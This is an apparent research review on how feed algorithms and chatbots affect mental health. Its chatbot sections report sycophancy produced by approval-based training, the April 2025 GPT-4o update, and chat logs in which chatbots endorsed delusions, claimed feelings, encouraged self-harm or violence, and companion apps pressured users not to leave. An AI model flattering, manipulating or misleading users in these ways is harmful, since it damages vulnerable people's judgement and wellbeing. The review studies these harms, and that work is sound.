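People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm off did not make users drop such accounts. A chronological feed can therefore still show posts from accounts that the algorithm first suggested. If this is true of subjects other than politics, users who found extreme dieting accounts through the algorithm would keep seeing them after it was turned off, and a short trial would underestimate the algorithm's influence.

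Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that William Brady's team recruited 2,000 users for an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, around the 2024 election. The experiment did not measure mental health. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write all three algorithms they tested. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

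*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) found that, after the election, people whose feed limited extreme posters enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The measures listed in its supplement include this kind of enjoyment but no scale of mood, anxiety, depression or general well-being, so the result does not show whether the feed improved users' mental health. Martin Saveski, who worked on a separate tool for re-ranking feeds, told the science journalist Simon Makin that the same method could be applied to well-being and mental health.

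### Hiding toxic posts

In the one experiment with a clear effect on clinical symptoms, hiding toxic posts made symptoms worse, the opposite of what most people would expect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, gave people a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension hid anything that it predicted at least a third of readers would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. It did not reorder the remaining posts, so the experiment tested filtering, not ranking.

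Participants answered two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression, at the start and after six weeks. Symptoms rose 0.15 standard deviations more among people with the filter than among people without it. On the original scales, the difference was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression. The share of people above the cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one scale rose 12 percentage points. A shift that large would matter to a clinician, although crossing a screening cutoff is not a diagnosis.

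To check whether people had simply disliked losing posts, the researchers had the extension hide roughly the same number of posts at random for half of the control group. Random hiding had no effect on symptoms.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter reduced users' contact with other people as well as their exposure to hostility. Even a rude post from a friend shows what people nearby are arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations among people with the filter, and symptoms worsened more among those who had more posts from ordinary acquaintances in their feeds. The effect was 0.17 for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 for people who mainly used X, but only 0.01 for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics and seldom know one another. People with the filter also became less likely to rate themselves as better than others, perhaps because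 they saw less bad behaviour to compare with their own.

The result needs replication. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, only 664 completed the second survey with the extension in use, although dropping out was unrelated to having the filter. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through, so fewer people answered them. One of the algorithms Stray and colleagues tested moved toxic posts down the feed on the same three platforms, with no detectable effect on well-being. Both results could be right, because moving a post down is a weaker change than hiding it and the two teams used different questionnaires, but the filter's effect could also be partly due to chance.

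The table puts the ranking and filtering results on one scale, where a positive number means better mental health. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors and P values.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | What it measured | Effect (standard deviations) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Any of five new algorithms | Well-being | −0.003 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
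| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts up, toxic posts down | Well-being | 0.003 | −0.05 to 0.06 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | Life satisfaction | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | Life satisfaction | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden | Anxiety and depression symptoms | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 |

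Leaving Facebook in 2020 improved people's scores by 0.06. The X experiment doesn't rule out that switching the algorithm on does this much harm, because its range extends to −0.10, so it is too early to conclude that ranking has no effect on mental health. None of these experiments covered TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, and none was designed to study adolescents.

### The dispute over adolescents

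Allcott and colleagues cite an index of young people's emotional state that worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that smartphones and social media caused much of the decline, especially among girls. Haidt made the case for a general audience in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Three other psychologists, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, think the evidence is far too weak to support that conclusion, and Odgers said so in a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*.

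The two sides argue about social media as a whole, and often about phones in general. Neither can cite an experiment on feed ranking in adolescents. They disagree about how large the effect is, whether unhappiness leads to social media use or the reverse, and whether trials on individuals can detect the harm.

### How large is the effect?

In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Such surveys contain so many questions about technology and well-being that researchers can get very different results depending on which questions they use, so they ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as little as eating potatoes did.

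Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied in 2020 that this average hides the problem because it combines social media with television and games, and girls with boys, when the strongest association is between heavy social media use and depression in girls. They also objected to "variation accounted for" as a measure because it can make a serious risk look trivial. Suppose, for example, that one teenager in ten uses social media heavily, and that 20% of heavy users are depressed compared with 10% of the rest. Heavy use would double the risk of depression but account for less than 1% of the variation in who is depressed.

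Their point about the measure is sound, but it doesn't show that the risk doubles. Researchers who look for the group with the strongest association will usually find one, partly by chance, which is the problem Orben and Przybylski were trying to avoid.

Researchers have since had the same argument about trials. In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media use and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch answered that Ferguson had mixed very short trials with longer ones. They argued that people who give up a habit may feel worse for the first few days, and that the trials that lasted several weeks mostly found benefits. The two large deactivation trials fit that pattern, but their benefits were only 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations. Even if every young person would gain 0.09 by leaving, that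 would make up only about a quarter of a decline of 0.37. Most of the participants were also well past adolescence.

### Does unhappiness come first?

Odgers argues that studies that follow young people over time tend to find that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. A depressed teenager may spend the evening scrolling because going out feels impossible.

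Orben, Przybylski and colleagues followed about 17,000 young people in Britain for a study published in 2022. At some ages, those who used social media more than usual were less satisfied with life a year later. This was true of girls at 11 to 13, boys at 14 and 15, and both at 19. A drop in life satisfaction also predicted more social media use a year later. The links were small in both directions and may not be causal.

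Haidt and Twenge's best answer is that reverse causation can't explain the results of randomised trials, because people are assigned at random to leave or stay. The trials support them on the direction of the effect, at least for adults, but also support Odgers's point that surveys are unreliable. In the 2018 trial, Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook's effect was far smaller than they would have estimated by comparing heavy and light users. In the 2020 trial, such comparisons were wrong in unpredictable directions. A strong correlation among teenagers is therefore a poor guide to how much better they would feel without social media.

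### Effects on a whole peer group

Haidt argues that trials on individuals miss the most important harm. When nearly everyone in a class is on Instagram, a girl who quits on her own misses jokes and invitations, while her friends still spend their evenings online. She may feel no better, although the whole class might be happier if everyone quit together.

Suppose Instagram spreads through a school and pupils see less of one another in person, which lowers everyone's well-being by five points on some scale, even for pupils who never join. A pupil who then leaves Instagram gains one point from scrolling less but loses one from missing out. A trial that pays a few pupils to leave would find no effect, even though every pupil is five points worse off than before Instagram spread. The researchers who ran the 2018 trial acknowledge this limitation, writing that removing a large share of users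 at once would probably have a different effect from removing a few.

Some evidence suggests that people feel caught in this way. In a 2025 paper on "collective traps", Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram. On average, students wanted to be paid to leave by themselves, but would pay to have everyone at their college leave, including them. This shows that many students would prefer a world without the apps, though not that the apps made them ill.

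The college roll-out study comes closest to measuring a group effect on mental health, because Facebook reached a whole campus at about the same time. Its estimate of 0.085 is close to the 0.09 from the 2018 trial, in which individuals left Facebook while their friends stayed. If group effects were much larger than individual ones, the campus estimate would arguably have been larger. But the comparison is loose, because students in 2005 used a much simpler Facebook, on computers, and had not grown up with it.

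To look for group effects on a larger scale, Przybylski and Matti Vuorre compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries with the well-being of nearly a million people between 2008 and 2019. They found no sign of widespread harm. This is a problem for the claim that social media damages whole societies. It is less of a problem for Haidt's claim about girls in early adolescence, because the survey included no one under 15 and many other things that affect well-being changed in those countries over the same years.

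A better test would randomly assign whole schools or friendship groups to leave a platform together, then compare them with groups that stayed. Bans for under-16s offer a natural experiment because they remove many adolescents at once, but governments do not introduce them at random, and some teenagers will evade them. Neither kind of study would isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm. To do that, researchers would have to change only the feed while a whole group kept using the platform with their friends.

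## How could a chatbot make someone's mental health worse?

Most explanations of how chatbots harm users begin with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Agreement is pleasant and usually harmless, but it can be dangerous for someone who is furious, hopeless or starting to lose touch with reality. Chatbots also generate declarations of love and messages urging users not to leave, and they answer the same anxious question at any hour.

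### How training on approval produces sycophancy

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to a prompt, "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

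One common signal comes from people who compare two replies and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. If the raters favour agreement, the reward model will too, and training will make the chatbot more agreeable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this step. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

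An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Before this training, a model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its replies and corrects the claim in the other 70%. Raters who see one reply of each kind prefer the agreeable one 60% of the time. Under the standard assumptions, training changes the odds of agreement like this:

new odds = old odds × (60/40)^β

The number β measures how much weight the training gives to high rewards. The model agrees with the false claim 39% of the time when β is 1 and 76% of the time when β is 5, so at the higher setting a mild preference among raters becomes the chatbot's usual behaviour.

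Researchers disagree about how strongly raters prefer agreeable replies. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested, and that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, analyzed three large sets of human ratings. When two replies differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two sets and 52% of the time in the third. The preference was often strongest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

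The Meta study weakens the simple claim that people reward flattery. But Shapira and colleagues' formula shows that even a weak preference can have a large effect, and in one dataset the preference was stronger for replies to false claims about morals or relationships, where it mattered. When users of a public chatbot-rating site judged these replies, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Among raters recruited from five countries for a project on diverse values, the less agreeable reply won slightly more often. The result therefore depends on which people a company asks and how it asks them.

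Developers also use language models as judges, with written criteria such as "supportiveness" or "empathy", and this may be another source of flattery besides human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose criteria of this kind that seemed likely to reward flattery and trained a small model against them. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the criteria played those values down.

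### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were using in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Feed designers face a similar problem when they choose the weights in a ranking formula.

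OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. User approval had helped to cause the problem, and the trial users' positive reactions then led OpenAI to overlook it and go ahead with the release.

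By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that something was wrong with the update. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not say in either of its two statements how many users the update harmed.

### Sycophancy and personal conflicts

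The best experimental evidence on how sycophancy affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approved of what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did, on average. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

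Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a version that approved of users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and others to a version that tended to disapprove.

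After discussing their own conflicts, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% of those in the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

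People nonetheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating them 9–15% higher in quality and saying they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply changed their judgement of the dispute just as much as when they thought a person had written it.

These experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more certain. The "dependence" in the title means trust and a stated intention to return after one exchange, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure mood or symptoms. Someone who stops apologising to friends might become lonelier, but a study would have to follow people for months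 to find out.

### How a suspicion can become a certainty

Sycophancy could do more serious damage when a user has a false belief. The user mentions the belief, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident and states it more strongly. Simple probability theory shows how confident a user can become this way, even one who reasons carefully.

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He describes what he has seen and asks a chatbot for its opinion. He assumes that an impartial adviser would agree with him 80% of the time if the plot were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Each agreement is then four times as likely if the plot is real, and Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his odds by four:

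new odds = old odds × (80/20)

His odds start at 1 to 9, or 10%. One agreement raises them to 4 to 9, or 31%. If he comes back each day with a new incident and gets the same response, he passes 99% on the fifth day. But this chatbot agrees with everyone, so it would have been just as likely to agree if there were no plot. Its agreement is therefore not evidence of a plot, and he should still be at 10%.

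The result depends on what he believes about the chatbot, as the table shows. If he thinks it flatters him half the time and is otherwise impartial, he expects it to agree 90% of the time if the plot is real and 60% of the time if it is not. Each agreement then multiplies his odds that the plot is real by only 1.5.

| Times the chatbot has agreed | He thinks it is impartial | He thinks it flatters half the time | He knows it always agrees |
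|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 99% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 86% | 10% |

Partial scepticism slows the growth of his belief in the plot but doesn't stop it. He does better if he starts by treating every rate of flattery, from never to always, as equally likely. If the chatbot then keeps agreeing with him, he grows more suspicious of it, and his confidence in the plot never passes 31%.

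Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a computer simulation to study a fuller version of this problem in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The simulated user must decide which of two views of the world is true, and starts by giving each a 50% chance. In each round, the user voices one of the views, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. With a set probability, it replies sycophantically, giving whatever evidence would best support the view the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user assumes that every reply is impartial and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

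The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with a completely sycophantic one, because the user became certain of whichever view they had favoured early on. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, the rate was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot.

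Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could not invent evidence. This made false certainties rarer but did not eliminate them, because the chatbot could still report truths selectively. The second was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let them estimate how often. This also helped a great deal, but the rate of false certainties remained above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user could easily detect the flattery. Some risk remained even with both remedies together, because selective truths are harder to recognise as flattery than inventions are.

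The simulation shows that a chatbot can mislead a user who is neither foolish nor ill. It doesn't measure how often this happens to real people, who, unlike the simulated user, can ask a friend, look something up or lose interest. The simulated user is also an ideal reasoner, so it would give up a false belief if it got good evidence against it, while someone with a delusion would not. The model can therefore explain how someone becomes very confident in a false belief, but not why they keep believing it despite such evidence.

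People may also respond to flattery less sensibly than the model assumes. Chandra and colleagues mention two men whose delusions kept getting worse even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. One thought he was trapped in a false universe, and the other thought he had made a major mathematical discovery.

The same kind of loop might deepen low mood or anxiety. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends repeatedly go over each other's problems and validate each other's negative thoughts. Co-rumination can increase anxiety and depression in adolescents. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending their model to cover it.

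### The chat logs of 19 users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and journalists had already written about some of them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

The team read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious. A language model then applied the codes to every message. When the researchers labelled 560 of the messages themselves, the model matched their majority label 78% of the time. Two researchers also checked every message the model marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts.

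The software found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages according to the paper's introduction, but more than 70% according to a chart caption. Both figures need careful interpretation because one of the markers is summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. A more worrying marker, attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas, appeared in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages. In 21.2%, the chatbot implied that it had feelings or consciousness. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. Around half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light.

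The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the person's pain in 66.2% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged it in a third, although the paper gives the latter figure as 17% elsewhere. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

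These percentages describe users the researchers selected because they had been harmed. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group, the study can't establish whether the chatbots were more sycophantic with these users than with the millions who came to no harm. The researchers had no medical records or diagnoses for most participants. Most of the conversations in which they could identify the model were with GPT-4o, so newer models may behave differently.

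### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

When deluded users' chat logs contain heavy flattery, the chatbot may have fed the delusion, or it may only have repeated what an already ill person was writing. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider both plausible. They propose a cycle that often begins with ordinary use for work or study. In this cycle, someone who is lonely or under stress moves on to personal subjects, stays up late talking, and hears none of the doubts that a friend or clinician might raise. But an illness that has already begun could also drive the long conversations, which might then make it worse.

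Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used essentially the same 19 logs to study the order of events. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then built a statistical model to predict each label from earlier ones. The model included the influence of the user and the chatbot on each other's later messages and on their own. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs much worse. So in these logs, what the chatbot wrote helped to predict what the user wrote next, even after accounting for what the user had already written.

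A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot's replies, but half of that effect faded within about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted almost twice as long. The largest influence overall was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which on average roughly tripled the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. The other three influences multiplied the odds by about 1.3 to 1.5.

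One bad reply from a chatbot could lead to more, because it generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, including its own previous replies. For example, once it has written that a user's theory will change physics, it is more likely to write things that fit with that claim. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem, and Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply.

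Predicting what comes next in a conversation is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment. If a user sleeps badly for a week, both sides of the conversation may become stranger even if neither caused the other to change. But a trial designed to induce delusions would be unethical, so such predictions may be the best evidence available for some time.

### Claims of feeling, memory and long conversations

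Chatbots can generate sentences such as "I love you" because their training text is full of them. A user who concludes that the chatbot is conscious may feel that they are abandoning someone when they close the app, or that someone has died when the software is updated. All 19 users in the chat logs expressed friendship or romantic interest towards a chatbot, and many worried that the company would erase "their" version. One began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of a character.

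Moore and colleagues found that chatbots often reciprocated users' romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send and receive them.

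Memory can make a chatbot more sycophantic from the first message of a new chat. Some services store facts about a user and add them to the text the model receives. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Agreement increased most when the models had a stored profile of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and also found that placing a matching profile directly before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

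If a chatbot's own earlier messages keep a delusion going, opening a new chat should help, but the chatbot's memory could undo that benefit by carrying the delusion over. One user in the logs carried over the chatbot's personality by hand, pasting a message into new conversations to restore it despite the chatbot's safeguards.

Many people suspect that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, but the chat logs offer suggestive evidence at best. Romantic messages and claims of consciousness were more common in longer conversations, but they may have been the reason those conversations were long. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment is some evidence that length alone is not the cause. Adding a long stretch of impersonal, analytical text slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while adding a personal conversation increased it, even when the conversation came from a different person.

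### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion chatbots respond to a goodbye by pressing the user to stay. De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps for this, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A language model played the user. After the companion had replied four times, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 responses to these farewells from each app and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions suggested that the user would miss out by leaving, or that the companion would suffer if abandoned. Others asked questions to pressure the user into answering, or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

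A company might train a chatbot to give such replies because they prolong conversations, but a chatbot could also learn them without anyone intending it, from stories, where characters often beg each other to stay. These replies could make it harder for a lonely person to go to bed or call a friend. But simulated users, like the test accounts on TikTok, cannot show how real people react.

### Reassurance that feeds a compulsion

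A chatbot might also harm someone with true answers. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive fears and feel driven to repeat certain acts, called compulsions, to relieve them. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. Imagine a woman who is afraid that she hit a cyclist on the way home without noticing. She asks a chatbot, which replies that she would almost certainly have felt the impact. She feels better for twenty minutes, then thinks of a detail she left out and asks again.

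Relief reinforces the habit of asking, so the urge returns more strongly. Therapists therefore help patients tolerate the doubt, and often ask relatives to stop giving reassurance. A relative will eventually notice the pattern or lose patience, but a chatbot may keep answering just as readily, at any hour. This argument extrapolates from what clinicians know about reassurance from other people, and testing it would require following patients who use chatbots for reassurance. Memory across chats seems to increase sycophancy, but it might help here by letting the software detect repeated questions.

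## Does regular chatbot use leave ordinary users better or worse off?

A few weeks of regular chatbot use seems to have little effect on most people's well-being. A conversation often lifts someone's mood for a while, but most trials of general-purpose and companion chatbots have found no lasting benefit, and two found that using them made people lonelier. The clearest benefits have come from chatbots built for mental health care, in trials with people who already had symptoms.

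### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT with three types of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice. They discussed whatever they liked, a set personal question each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

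The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better than not using it. Loneliness fell very slightly over the four weeks, and so did contact with other people, but the researchers point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that among people who spent the same amount of time chatting, voice users ended the trial less lonely and less dependent than text users. People given personal topics ended it lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The abstract of the revised version reports no significant effects of this kind. It reports only that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, which is the result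 Diel and colleagues cite in their review.

### Why heavy use can't be read as a cause

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but not how long participants used the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28.

Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but half the participants have a bad month because, say, a relationship ends or a friend moves away. These people become lonelier and chat for six minutes a day, while everyone else chats for four. The heavier users will end the month lonelier, even though chatting didn't cause it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't remove this correlation, because the bad month came after that measurement.

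Comparing conditions "at equal use", as the first version did, can show an effect that doesn't exist. In the same example, suppose talking aloud takes longer, so voice adds two minutes to everyone's day. In the voice group, people having a bad month now chat for eight minutes and the others for six. Among people who chat for six minutes, the text users are all having a bad month and the voice users are all having an ordinary one, so voice appears to protect people from loneliness even though it doesn't.

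In the real trial, people used the neutral voice for 5.6 minutes a day and the expressive voice for 6.2, compared with 4.4 for text. This problem could therefore have produced some of the differences in the first version, but it can't easily explain all of them. People with personal topics chatted for less time than those who chose their own, so by the same reasoning they should have looked more dependent at equal use, but they looked less dependent.

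Researchers have to assign the amount of use to find out whether more use does harm. The voice conditions did this unintentionally, because people randomly assigned to them used the chatbot for longer than others. If the extra time were harmful, the voice groups should have ended up worse off overall, but the revised abstract reports no such difference. However, an extra minute or two a day is a weak test, and voice may have effects of its own.

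### Compared with word games, a stranger and a journal

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games, for 21 days. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with relationships. A trial with about 90 people in each group has a good chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores, but it could easily miss an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook.

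People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more, and people who wanted company tended to see it as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be how chatbots come to influence people's social lives. However, the measure of influence combined helpful and harmful effects. The researchers also didn't assign participants to see Replika as humanlike, so this finding, like the one about minutes, can't establish cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial ended, which gives little support to the idea that companion chatbots are unusually addictive.

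*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a University of British Columbia trial of 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, they texted every day with a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot users ended up as lonely as the journal writers, although their negative mood eased immediately after texting, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*.

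The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person, and the researchers suspect that caring for someone else helps people feel less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the study. The pairs had met briefly in person, which gave the human partners an advantage. The students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left both the chatbot and the human partners less room to help.

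### A month of personal conversations

In the largest trial, a French study titled *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other half to carry on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

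*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the analysis plan written before the trial, set out opposing predictions. Putting worries into words might help people cope and encourage them to see friends, or it might keep them dwelling on their problems and replace some of their time with other people. The results favoured the pessimistic predictions. People assigned to the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings and ate more dinners alone. They also spent less time with friends and family, though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with an AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call a friend.

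This is the strongest evidence so far that a general-purpose chatbot can make ordinary users feel worse, but the harm may be small. The researchers planned a trial that could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, so even a very small change could show up clearly. The effect on people who followed the instructions could be larger than the reported average, because the main analysis compares everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone who was not, including people who ignored the instructions. If only half of a group follows the instructions, an average effect of 0.05 implies an effect of about 0.10 on those who do.

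It is also unclear how much of the harm the AI caused. The chatbot group had to think about their feelings, goals and concerns every day, but the comparison group did not. A third group writing about the same subjects in a diary would have shown whether daily self-examination has the same effect without a chatbot. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, which may have affected how lonely they said they were but is less likely to explain the extra dinners alone.

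A British trial offers only a partial check, because everyone in it talked to a chatbot and only the subject varied. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,028 adults who resembled the British population talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to discuss British policy debates. Afterwards, the emotional group scored 0.06 standard deviations worse than the policy group on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being.

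This apparent support for the French result may instead reflect a benefit that people who discussed their emotions missed. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, people who had discussed their emotions every weekday were doing about as well as those who had talked once, while people who had discussed politics every weekday were doing 0.09 standard deviations better. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the one between topics. It is also unclear why discussing politics with an AI would improve mental health.

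### Warm and flattering chatbots

Kirk and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They took an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming to have feelings and taking an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely warm, and randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

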